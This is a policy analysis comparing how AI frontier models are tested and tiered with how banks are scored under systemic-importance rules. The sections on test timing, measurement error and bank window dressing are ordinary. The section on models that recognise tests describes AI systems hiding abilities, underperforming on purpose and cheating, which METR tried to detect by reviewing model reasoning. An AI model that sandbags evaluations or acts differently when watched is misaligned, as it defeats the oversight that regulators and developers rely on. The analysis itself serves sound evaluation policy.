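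Anthropic's earlier rules were easier to check from outside. It first tested every three months, and in October 2024 it switched to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also disclosed finishing one round three days late to improve the quality of the tests. A strict deadline can therefore produce worse evidence, particularly if a test takes weeks to prepare.

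OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from testing at fixed multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling. Its April 2025 version instead tied tests to events such as a new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing one, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version used early-warning tests, with alert levels low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing.

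| Document | Regular interval | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes, incidents, better test methods, triggers set by the provider |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months of improvements after pretraining | Fourfold effective compute |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months | Significantly more capable or riskier model |
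| OpenAI, April 2025 | None fixed | New frontier model, significant change in deployment, unexpected gain |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adjusted to the rate of progress | Alert level on early-warning tests |

The newer rules respond better to changes that a compute figure misses, such as gains from reinforcement learning. But an outsider can check whether six months have passed much more easily than they can judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable. A legal rule could keep the event triggers and add a maximum interval between tests.

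### What a yearly test would have missed

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

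In January 2026 no model had completed even the easy range, and by January 2027 at least two could reliably complete the hardest. A regulator that tested only each January would have missed both steps and relied for most of the year on a result that was out of date by April. Tests every six months would have caught the first step in July but could have missed the second until January. Quarterly tests would have done better, because an October round could have included GPT-6 Astra.

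These results come from different models, so they are a better guide to how often a regulator should test the frontier than to how often it should retest an old model. The arrival of a new model would have been the most effective trigger for testing here. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it every time it completed a run. A developer that counted only full successes would have seen no gradual rise before the jump, so a screening test should also record partial progress, such as how many stages of an attack the model completes.

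A single model's classification can also change quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold in its framework. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can, without human direction, find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them.

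General measures of progress also suggest that a year between tests is too long. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that pace, the best models' time horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and 10-fold in a year.

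Tests also need replacing once the leading models complete them every time, because repeating them can no longer show which model is more capable or how fast the models are improving. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Testers therefore need harder tests in reserve, along with some old tasks to compare results over time.

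The evidence supports fully testing every significantly new frontier model and leaving no more than about three months between tests of frontier models. Six months seems a reasonable maximum for an older model that nobody has modified, as long as new tools, incidents or better elicitation methods trigger an earlier test.

### Random error near the threshold

A model's score can vary each time it takes a test, so a model close to a capability threshold can score above it on one run and below it on another. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the model's true score, its average over a very large number of runs, is 52, so it belongs in the stricter tier. Scores from single runs vary around 52 with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 48 and 56. A *false pass* is a result below the threshold for a model whose true score is above it.

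If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a false pass is:

Φ((cutoff − average measured score) ÷ (4 ÷ √number of runs))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For one run and a cutoff of 50, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation, which lowers the chance to 16%. Averaging sixteen lowers it to 2%.

The regulator can also add a safety margin. If a provider has to show a score below 46 instead of 50, the chance of a false pass on a single run falls to 7%. However, the margin also makes harmless models more likely to fail. A model with a true score of 45 would score below 50 on a single run 89% of the time, but below 46 only 60% of the time. Sixteen runs would raise that 60% to 84%.

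Averaging removes only random error. If the testers use poor prompts or an outdated scaffold, every run comes out too low. Suppose this costs the model 3 points, so that its average measured score is 49:

| Runs averaged | Good elicitation, cutoff 50 | Good elicitation, cutoff 46 | Weak elicitation, cutoff 50 | Weak elicitation, cutoff 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.1% | 69% | 7% |
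| 16 | 2% | Under 0.1% | 84% | 0.1% |

When elicitation is weak and there is no safety margin, more runs make a false pass more likely, because they give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

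The size of the margin is hard to justify scientifically. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous capability. The company dropped the number in 2024 because it could not confidently predict with its methods how much buffer it needed. The May 2025 version required models without the stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, leaving the size of the margin to judgement.

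A retest rule also has to prevent providers from choosing their best result. If a provider could run the test four times and submit only the lowest score, the 31% chance of a false pass would rise to 77%. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. The tester also needs a rule for interrupted runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs on Zero Energy, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run after 11 successes. Counting such a run as a failure would lower the model's score because of a problem with the infrastructure.

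### Why a low result needs stronger evidence

If a model breaks into a network once, and the testers can rule out a mistake or outside help, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, the task may have been too hard, but the model may also have had bad luck, poor prompts, too little time or the wrong tools. A real attacker could spend months trying again with better prompts and tools.

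Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. It has a 28% chance of failing 12 times in a row, which could lead a tester to conclude that it lacks the ability. Over 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success.

That many runs may be affordable. The institute's median cost for a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. The result would still apply only to that network, scaffold and time limit. A provider that wants to show its model is below the threshold should therefore also test other networks, give the model the best available tools and let experts try to improve its performance through further training.

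High results can also mislead. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in the Zero Energy test, a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

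Tests for a capability threshold should be run with the safeguards switched off, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the model may be able to remove them. To learn how dangerous the public version is, a regulator needs a second test with the safeguards on. If the regulator used only the second test, a model could seem to lose a capability whenever its developer added a filter.

A falsely high test result burdens a provider with unnecessary duties until the next test, but a falsely low one can remove safeguards from a model that needs them. When the evidence is unclear, it therefore makes sense to leave the model in the stricter tier.

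### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may hide an ability or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognized when OpenAI was evaluating it. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discussed limitations including that test recognition might be more common than the company believed and that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities. Both reports make a low score weaker evidence, without showing that any particular low score is false.

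Repeating the same test doesn't solve this, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, train the model to perform well on them, or read its written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described using the last approach on OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. This approach depends on the written reasoning being a reasonably faithful record of how the model reached its answers.

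Measurement is also becoming harder for more ordinary reasons. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Tasks that take a skilled person days are expensive to write and to compare with human performance, and many have no single correct answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

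One way to cross Anthropic's current version of that threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible main cause. No benchmark can settle whether that has happened. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it used a different baseline. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

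Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026, to make it clearer and closer to what the company had intended. Such changes can improve a definition, but they make tests done before and after hard to compare. When a definition changes between tests, the tester should report the new result under both versions, so that readers can see whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the definition.

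### Who should run the retest

Developers have the best access to their models and know how to get the most out of them. They can also run screening tests during training, long before an outsider could. But a developer that would avoid costly duties if its model scored low has little reason to look hard for prompts that raise the score.

A government institute has no such interest and can draw on secret knowledge about threats. The AI Security Institute designed its harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But its capacity is limited. The December results cover three models from one company, and the institute expects to test other companies' models later.

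Private evaluators add capacity, though they rely on the developer for access. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its study of Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

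METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. At the pace METR measured, the leading models' time horizon would have doubled in that time. A reviewer who starts only after the company has finished its report may therefore be too late to influence decisions about the models it covers.

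Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It requires a full external review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review of any report, but a review it requests may be private or cover only some sections. The EU Code goes further and normally requires independent external evaluations as well as internal ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts this requirement among the Code's advances. A provider can skip the external evaluations if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

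It would be sensible for developers to do the frequent screening and for the regulator to accept their results when they put a model *above* the threshold, since a company rarely gains by exaggerating a danger that brings it more duties. For a result *below* the threshold, which could help the provider leave the tier, an independent tester should choose the tasks, set the number of runs and see every result. The tester also needs permission to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and the regulator should be able to read evidence that is withheld from the public.

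## How firms lower their measured size, and what averaging does about it

Most of a bank's G-SIB score depends on its balance sheet on the last day of its financial year, and the score affects its capital surcharge for at least a year. A bank that scores 230 instead of 229 needs extra capital equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion if those assets are €1,000 billion. A bank that expects to land slightly above a threshold therefore has a strong reason to shrink for a few days at the end of December and grow back in January.

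A bank can quickly cut back on short-term business with other financial firms, but it can't call in its mortgages for a week. Studies of window dressing have concentrated on derivatives traded outside exchanges and on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. Payments and underwriting are harder to window-dress because the score already uses full-year totals for them.

When some banks shrink, others can end up with higher scores, because each score is a share of a total. For example, a bank with €30,000 billion of derivatives in a sample that holds €800,000 billion would score 375 for that indicator. If other banks cut their derivatives by €80,000 billion at year-end, the first bank's score would rise to 417, although its own business hasn't changed. Derivatives make up a fifteenth of the overall score, so the bank would gain about 3 points overall. If it would otherwise have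 scored 228, it would now score 231 and move up a bucket.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, cite research showing that banks focused on capital markets find window dressing easier than retail banks do. Retail banks are therefore the most likely to lose out. Clients can also suffer, because markets become more volatile and harder to use when many banks pull back at once.

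### Year-end scores and the rest of the year

Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik used supervisory data to estimate what EU banks' systemic importance scores would have been at the end of each quarter. The global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) scored markedly lower at year-end than in the neighbouring quarters, mainly because they had reduced their derivatives and their business with other financial institutions. According to Naylor and colleagues, the study estimated that, because of these lower scores, up to 13 banks faced lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 and three avoided designation.

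Banks with stronger capital ratios shrank less, as did banks with high national surcharges. The second result makes sense because a bank normally has to meet only the higher of its national and G-SIB surcharges. If the national one is higher, a lower G-SIB score doesn't reduce the bank's capital requirement.

Markus Behn and three co-authors reached similar conclusions in a 2019 European Central Bank working paper and found that banks closer to a threshold tended to shrink more. In the United States, Federal Reserve economists Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found that G-SIBs reduced their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. The difference grew after the surcharges began to take effect in 2016.

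These results are consistent with banks shrinking to lower their surcharges, but other explanations are possible. Business slows over the holidays, and several bank levies and other capital rules also use year-end figures. G-SIBs also differ from smaller banks in their activities and the rules they face, and some of those rules arrived at about the same time as the surcharges.

### Banks just below a threshold

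Naylor and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing banks that had different amounts to gain. They used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. Together, these banks held 97% of the world's derivatives traded outside exchanges. For each bank, they measured how far its derivatives fell at year-end below the average of the quarters before and after.

The average fall since 2016 was larger among banks with more reason to shrink:

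| Banks | Number | Average year-end fall in derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| All banks in the study | 70 | 9% |
| Banks focused on capital markets | 36 | 14% |
| Of these, banks whose G-SIB surcharge is at least as high as their national one | 17 | 18% |
| Of these, banks typically just below a threshold | 10 | 22% |

To isolate the effect of the surcharges, the researchers compared 15 banks that had usually scored no more than 40 points below a threshold with the other 55. Before 2016, derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end in both groups. Afterwards, the year-end fall grew to more than 20% in 2019 among the 15 banks but hardly changed in the other group. After adjusting for size, business model, capital, country and which surcharge applied, they found that the surcharges increased the year-end fall at the 15 banks by about 8 percentage points.

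Those banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, and 8% of that is €28 trillion, which the researchers round to €30 trillion. They attribute about half of the total year-end fall to the G-SIB rules. In a shorter account of the study, Naylor, Corrias and Welz put the effect at 3% to 5% of global activity. The euro amounts are the face value of the contracts, which is far more than the banks could lose on them.

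This is good evidence of cause and effect. Holidays or tax planning could explain the result only if they began to affect the banks near a threshold more than the others just when the surcharges arrived. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in 2020 or 2021, perhaps because fewer of the 15 banks were then close to a threshold. The study also groups banks by their reported scores, which window dressing lowers, so some banks may have qualified as "just below" because they had already shrunk. For repos, the estimated effect was larger, at 13 percentage points, but much less certain.

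The paper also defines the year-end fall inconsistently. The printed formula gives twice the ordinary percentage, but the text describes a value of −100% as a bank that more than doubled its derivatives, which fits the ordinary percentage. If the calculations did use the printed formula, the effect in euros would be half as large.

### The banks' reply

The Financial Services Forum argues that there is no clear evidence of window dressing by its members, the eight US G-SIBs. It compared their scores from 2018 to 2023 with those of other large US banks, which are too far below the cutoff to have any reason to shrink. In both groups, some scores rose between the third and fourth quarters and others fell. The Forum adds that companies do tax planning and renegotiate contracts at the end of the year, and that a falling score doesn't show intent.

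This comparison could easily miss the effect that Naylor and colleagues found. If a bank that scores 375 for derivatives and 283 overall cut its derivatives by a fifth, its overall score would fall by only 5 points, or less than 2%. Ordinary changes in the rest of its business could hide that. The Forum also compares the fourth quarter only with the third, so growth during the quarter can mask a temporary cut. And it treats all G-SIBs alike, although a bank far from a threshold gains little by shrinking. We would therefore expect some scores to rise even if other banks were window dressing.

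The Forum is right that a year-end fall alone proves little. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to other causes, and their result is an average over many countries, so it does not show what any particular US bank did. The Forum also complains that regulators' research ignored other explanations, but this study was designed to separate those explanations from the effect of the surcharges.

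Averaging would probably have only a modest effect on overall scores. The Federal Reserve estimated in its March 2026 proposal that it would raise Method 1 scores by 2% to 3% and Method 2 scores by about 2%, on average across the eight banks. The Federal Reserve compared year-end figures from 2017 to 2024 with those from the other quarters, and assumed that all year-end dips would disappear. It describes the estimates as high because some dips would probably remain. For a bank with a score of 225, an increase of 2% to 3% is about 5 to 7 points, which matters only near a threshold.

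### Averages instead of year-end values

The obvious remedy is to measure banks throughout the year. In its March 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee considered requiring banks to report and disclose their indicators as averages over the reporting year. In 2019 it had already added averages to the disclosure rules for the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Banks now have to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside the quarter-end figures.

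The leverage ratio also offers some evidence that averaging works. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other places had to average their daily positions. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, whose study Naylor and colleagues summarise, found that EU banks pulled out of repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others.

The Federal Reserve's proposal chooses a frequency for each indicator:

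| Indicators | Proposed measurement for US G-SIBs |
|---|---|
| Amounts owed by and to financial institutions, derivatives, trading and available-for-sale securities | Average of daily values |
| Securities issued, assets in custody, Level 3 assets, cross-border claims and liabilities | Average of monthly values |
| Total exposures | Average over the whole year instead of the fourth quarter |
| Payments and underwriting | Totals for the year, as now |

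Banks can easily change the items in the first row for a few days, and they already track much of the data daily for other purposes. Daily figures would add less for Level 3 assets, which are hard to sell, or for a bank's own securities, whose value depends largely on its share price. For cross-border claims, staff sometimes have to check by hand where a guarantor or collateral is located, so daily reporting would be expensive.

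The Federal Reserve expects some banks to need new staff and computer systems but calls the likely increase in costs modest. The Forum says daily reporting would substantially increase the cost and burden. Neither gives a figure for the cost of averaging that would settle the disagreement. The proposal limits the burden by requiring daily and monthly data only from G-SIBs. Other large banks would average four quarter-end values.

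This creates a weakness at the tier's entry threshold. A bank just below 130 points would have the most to gain from a lower score, but the rules would measure it on only four days a year. That matters little in the United States now, where the Forum says no other bank is close to the cutoff. It would matter more in a tier with many firms near the cutoff.

The Basel Committee's final amendments of October 2026 take effect only when countries write them into their own rules. The Federal Reserve proposed its version before the Committee finished those amendments and has not yet adopted it.

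### One bank under both rules

Suppose a bank scores 236 on an ordinary day, which puts it in bucket 2 with a surcharge of 1.5%. It scores 375 for derivatives, 300 for amounts financial institutions owe it, 125 for amounts it owes them, and 400 for trading and available-for-sale securities. Each of these four indicators counts for a fifteenth of the overall score.

In the last ten business days of December, the bank cuts its derivatives by 20% and the other three items by 10%. If nothing else changes, including the sample totals, its overall score falls by:

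(75 + 30 + 12.5 + 40) ÷ 15 = 10.5 points

The year-end score is 225.5, or 226 after rounding, so the bank drops into bucket 1 and its surcharge falls to 1.0%. With risk-weighted assets of €1,000 billion, it needs €5 billion less capital. If the score were instead a daily average over 250 business days, ten days of shrinking would lower it by only 0.4 points, and the surcharge would stay at 1.5%.

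The table also shows a bank that shrinks around the end of every month, for 60 business days a year in total.

| Measurement | Shrinks once, in December | Shrinks every month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 226 (1.0%) | 226 (1.0%) |
| Average of 12 month-end values | 235 (1.5%) | 226 (1.0%) |
| Average of daily values | 236 (1.5%) | 233 (1.5%) |

Using monthly values stops a single cut in December from working, but a bank could still lower its measured size with regular cuts. It would lose much more business that way, so fewer banks would find it worthwhile. Under the daily average, this bank would have to stay small for more than 60% of the year to reach bucket 1. That would be a real reduction in size, which the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

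Averages also respond slowly to real changes. If a bank permanently sells a large business in October, the year's average still includes that business for three-quarters of the year. A bank that buys one in October will look smaller than it is. For this reason, the Federal Reserve asked for comments on how to treat mergers and sales.

### What counts as one model

Averaging can't help with training compute, the main measure in AI, because compute is a running total that never falls at a measuring date. An average would understate it, since if a developer trained a model at a steady pace all year, the average of the running total would be half the final amount. A closer parallel to window dressing is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, which averaging doesn't fix either.

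A model's compute figure can still depend heavily on which computation is counted toward it. Developers often train one base model and turn it into several versions. Suppose the base takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer then spends 1.5 × 10^24 on a version for programming and the same on a version for medicine. Counting the base, each version took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, while the whole family took 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it.

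The European Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle, so a provider can't restart the count of training compute by renaming an updated model. It is less clear how to count compute when a model splits into separate branches. For estimating capabilities, it makes sense to count all the training that went into a particular version and leave out training that only improved another branch. If the developer later merges the two versions, or trains one on the other's output, the count should include the training of both.

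The EU and California both count later fine-tuning, so an update after release can move a model that was slightly below the threshold into the tier. The developer therefore has to keep a running total for as long as it trains the model. This is more work than counting only the first run, but under that simpler rule, two models with the same total training could end up in different tiers because one developer had split the training into stages.

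### Models modified by another company

When another company does the further training, the law also has to specify who is responsible. The one-third rule in the Commission's guidelines is based on the added compute relative to the original, which exempts the many businesses that only adapt a model to their own documents or customers.

The original model's training compute may be a trade secret. If the modifying company can't find out or estimate it, under the guidelines it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model took 10^26 FLOP to train, this limit is a tenth of what the ordinary rule would allow, so the original developer's secrecy may make the modifier a provider at a much lower level of compute.

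A relative rule also has to cover additions that are small compared with the original training compute but push the total over a fixed threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. On the one-third test alone, the second company would not become a provider, and the original provider's own training remains below the threshold. The rules need to specify whether anyone then has the upper-tier duties and how to count successive modifications.

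### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output. This can give the small model abilities that would otherwise have taken much more training, so its own training compute can be a poor guide to what it can do.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A trillion-parameter model generated 2.5 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so generating those tokens took another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

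| What the count includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10^24 |
| Training the small model and generating the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and the training of the larger model, if that took 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The EU's count includes synthetic data but doesn't mention the training of the model that produced it. This suggests that the middle row applies, which puts the small model just above the threshold. California's definition seems closer to the first row.

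Counting the larger model's entire training would go too far, because any model trained on even a little of its output would enter the tier, however small or weak. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the bill it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This would have excluded small experiments, although cost is also only a rough guide to capability. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

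Computation is also hard to count when developers use synthetic data that someone else has published, because they may not know which model generated it or how much computation that took. A counting rule could set a standard estimate per token, or it could exclude public datasets and rely on capability tests to identify unusually capable small models. The second option is simpler, but it works only if the regulator can place a model in the tier based on those tests.

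### Users and revenue

The number of users is the AI measure most like a bank's balance sheet because it can go down as well as up, so an average would be useful here. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, already classifies the largest platforms by their average monthly active users over six months. The AI Act instead refers to *registered* business users, so a regulator would first have to decide how to treat accounts that nobody uses any more.

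For revenue, the main questions are whose revenue counts and which sales count. California's test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if it belongs to a group that earns $20 billion. The Basel Committee similarly scores whole banking groups. California's test excludes the revenue of a large investor that doesn't control the laboratory, so the outcome can depend on what counts as control.

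Anthropic's proposal for a federal law counts only revenue from AI, which fits the purpose better but is harder to calculate. If a company sells office software with an AI assistant for a single price, someone has to decide how much of that price is AI revenue. A developer that sells through a cloud company may also record either the customer's full payment or only its own share. California counts all revenue, so nobody has to split the price of a bundle, but the question of how to record cloud sales can arise there too.

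Revenue already covers a whole year, so a few quiet days in December make little difference to it. Averaging over several years would smooth out an unusually good or bad year, but it would also delay the entry of fast-growing companies. The table compares the two methods for a threshold of $500 million:

| Revenue in three successive years | Latest year | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, $300 million, $900 million | $900 million (in the tier) | $433 million (outside) |
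| $700 million, $650 million, $490 million | $490 million (outside) | $613 million (in the tier) |

A three-year average of revenue would leave out a fast-growing company just as it was becoming a major developer. But it would also keep a small dip below the threshold from immediately ending an established company's extra duties. A law could avoid the drawback and keep the benefit by using either the latest revenue or the three-year average, whichever is higher. A company would then enter the tier on its latest revenue but leave only when its average had fallen below the threshold as well.

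## What happens at the edge of a tier

Regulators call it a cliff effect when a very small change in a measured quantity causes a large jump in duties. For example, the duties attached to a bank's score rise in steps, so a single extra point can increase them sharply.

Suppose a US bank with $1.7 trillion in risk-weighted assets gains one point on its Method 2 score and moves into the next band. Its surcharge rises by 0.5 percentage points, so it needs another $8.5 billion of capital (0.005 × $1.7 trillion). If the step were 0.1 percentage points, it would need another $1.7 billion. Better Markets (2026) puts the cost of a half-point step for JPMorgan at $10.2 billion.

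How a firm responds to a threshold depends on how much its obligations increase there and on what it would have to give up to stay below it. Banks near a threshold often give up very little by staying below it, and the same might be true of some AI developers.

### Narrower steps for US banks

The Federal Reserve made its bands 100 points wide in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's business would not usually change its surcharge. It has since observed that Method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. It proposed narrower bands in a 2023 Federal Register notice and again in March 2026.

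Under the 2026 version, the surcharge would rise by 0.1 points for every 20 points of score. For scores of 190 or more, the rule is:

surcharge = 1.0% + 0.1% × (score − 189) ÷ 20, with the result of the division rounded up to a whole number

The table applies both sets of bands to the bank with $1.7 trillion in risk-weighted assets.

| Method 2 score | Present surcharge | Proposed surcharge | Change in capital |
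|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% | +$3.4 billion |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% | −$3.4 billion |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% | None |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% | +$3.4 billion |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% | −$3.4 billion |

(The Federal Reserve's notice gives 2.5% for a score of 280, but the 280 appears to be a typo for 480.) Each point of score costs an average of $85 million under either system. The new bands would only spread that cost more evenly.

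The narrower bands would still raise surcharges for banks near the top of a current band, where scores cluster. The size of the increase depends on how the new bands line up with the old ones. If the new bands had started from the bottom of each old band, the surcharge for a bank with a score of 229 would have gone from 1.0% to 1.4%. The 2026 version centres them on the old bands, so the narrower bands alone would not raise any bank's surcharge by more than 0.2 percentage points.

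This explains why banks could support narrower bands but oppose a particular proposal for them. *US G-Sibs face higher add-ons in Barr's surcharge framework review* reported that Barr's plan could raise requirements by 0.1 to 0.4 points, possibly at all eight US G-SIBs. The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2024) supported narrower bands but wanted the Federal Reserve to reassign the surcharges so that the change did not raise requirements. The 2026 proposal combines narrower bands with a cut in the coefficients, and JPMorgan Chase (2026) welcomed the smaller steps. The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026) focused their demands on the size of that cut, the transition and the frequency of averaging.

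### Whether narrower steps stop window dressing

In their 2024 letter, the two industry groups argued that narrower bands would remove the incentive to shrink at the reporting date, making daily averaging unnecessary. AFREF (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, agreed that the current bands are too broad and make manipulation easier. Better Markets calls wide bands the root of the problem but also wants averaging.

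A simple calculation supports Better Markets on this point. Suppose a bank can lower its score by 10 points for a few days in December, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band. If bands are 100 points wide, the bank has a 10% chance of dropping into a lower band and reducing its capital requirement by 0.5 percentage points. If they are 20 points wide, it has a 50% chance of reducing the requirement by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.05 percentage points in both cases, or $850 million of capital for the bank in the example.

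Narrower bands therefore give many banks, rather than a few, a reward for shrinking, but the reward is smaller. The smaller reward should still discourage some window dressing, because shrinking costs money and holding $1.7 billion less capital may not be worth the lost business. But a bank that can shrink cheaply would have a reason to do so in more years than before.

Better Markets would go further and make the bands 10 points wide, although its letter wrongly suggests that the proposed bands are 50 points wide. If the average cost per point stayed the same, each step would be 0.05 points, but the expected saving from this trick would not change.

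### The case for wider steps

A bank whose score rises by 15 points a year would change bands about once every seven years under the present rule, and in three years out of four under the proposed one. Each change would be a fifth as large, but managers would have to revise their capital plans more often. Wide bands also filter out small score movements that have little to do with risk, such as those caused by market prices.

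Better Markets expected banks to raise this objection and argued that it deserves little weight, because the same banks cut their balance sheets every December to avoid crossing a threshold. The December cuts are a reason to distrust some banks, but they don't answer the objection, because a bank that never manipulates its score also has to plan.

The timetable is a better answer, because it would give a bank at least a year to raise the extra capital. According to the two industry groups' 2026 letter, a surcharge calculated by the end of 2027 would apply from January 2028 if it was lower than the old one, but only from January 2029 if it was higher. A bank could also hold a reserve of 0.1 or 0.2 points above its requirement, which would cover one or two of the new steps but less than half of an old one.

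Some cliffs would remain under the proposal because the Federal Reserve would keep the half-point steps in Method 1 for consistency with other countries. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) notes that Method 1 would set the requirement for two of the eight US G-SIBs, up from none now. If one of these banks moved from 1.5% to 2.0% under Method 1 while Method 2 gave 1.4%, its requirement would rise by the full half point.

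The other cliff is at the entrance to the tier. A US bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets and a Method 1 score of 129 has no G-SIB surcharge. At 130 it must hold extra capital of at least 1.0% of those assets, or $5 billion, and it also faces rules on long-term debt that don't apply to other banks in the same form. Narrower steps inside the tier don't change this jump. For AI this second cliff matters more, because most AI tiers have no steps inside them.

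### Banks that stay below a threshold or jump past it

The Dodd-Frank Act set entry thresholds of this kind for smaller US banks, at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. At about $10 billion, a bank came under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a cap roughly halved the average fee it could earn from merchants on debit card payments. The heavier capital and liquidity standards began at $50 billion.

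Suppose that crossing $10 billion costs a bank $20 million a year, and that it otherwise earns 1% of its assets:

| Assets | Profit before the cost | Profit after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion | $99 million | $99 million |
| $10.1 billion | $101 million | $81 million |
| $11.9 billion | $119 million | $99 million |
| $15 billion | $150 million | $130 million |

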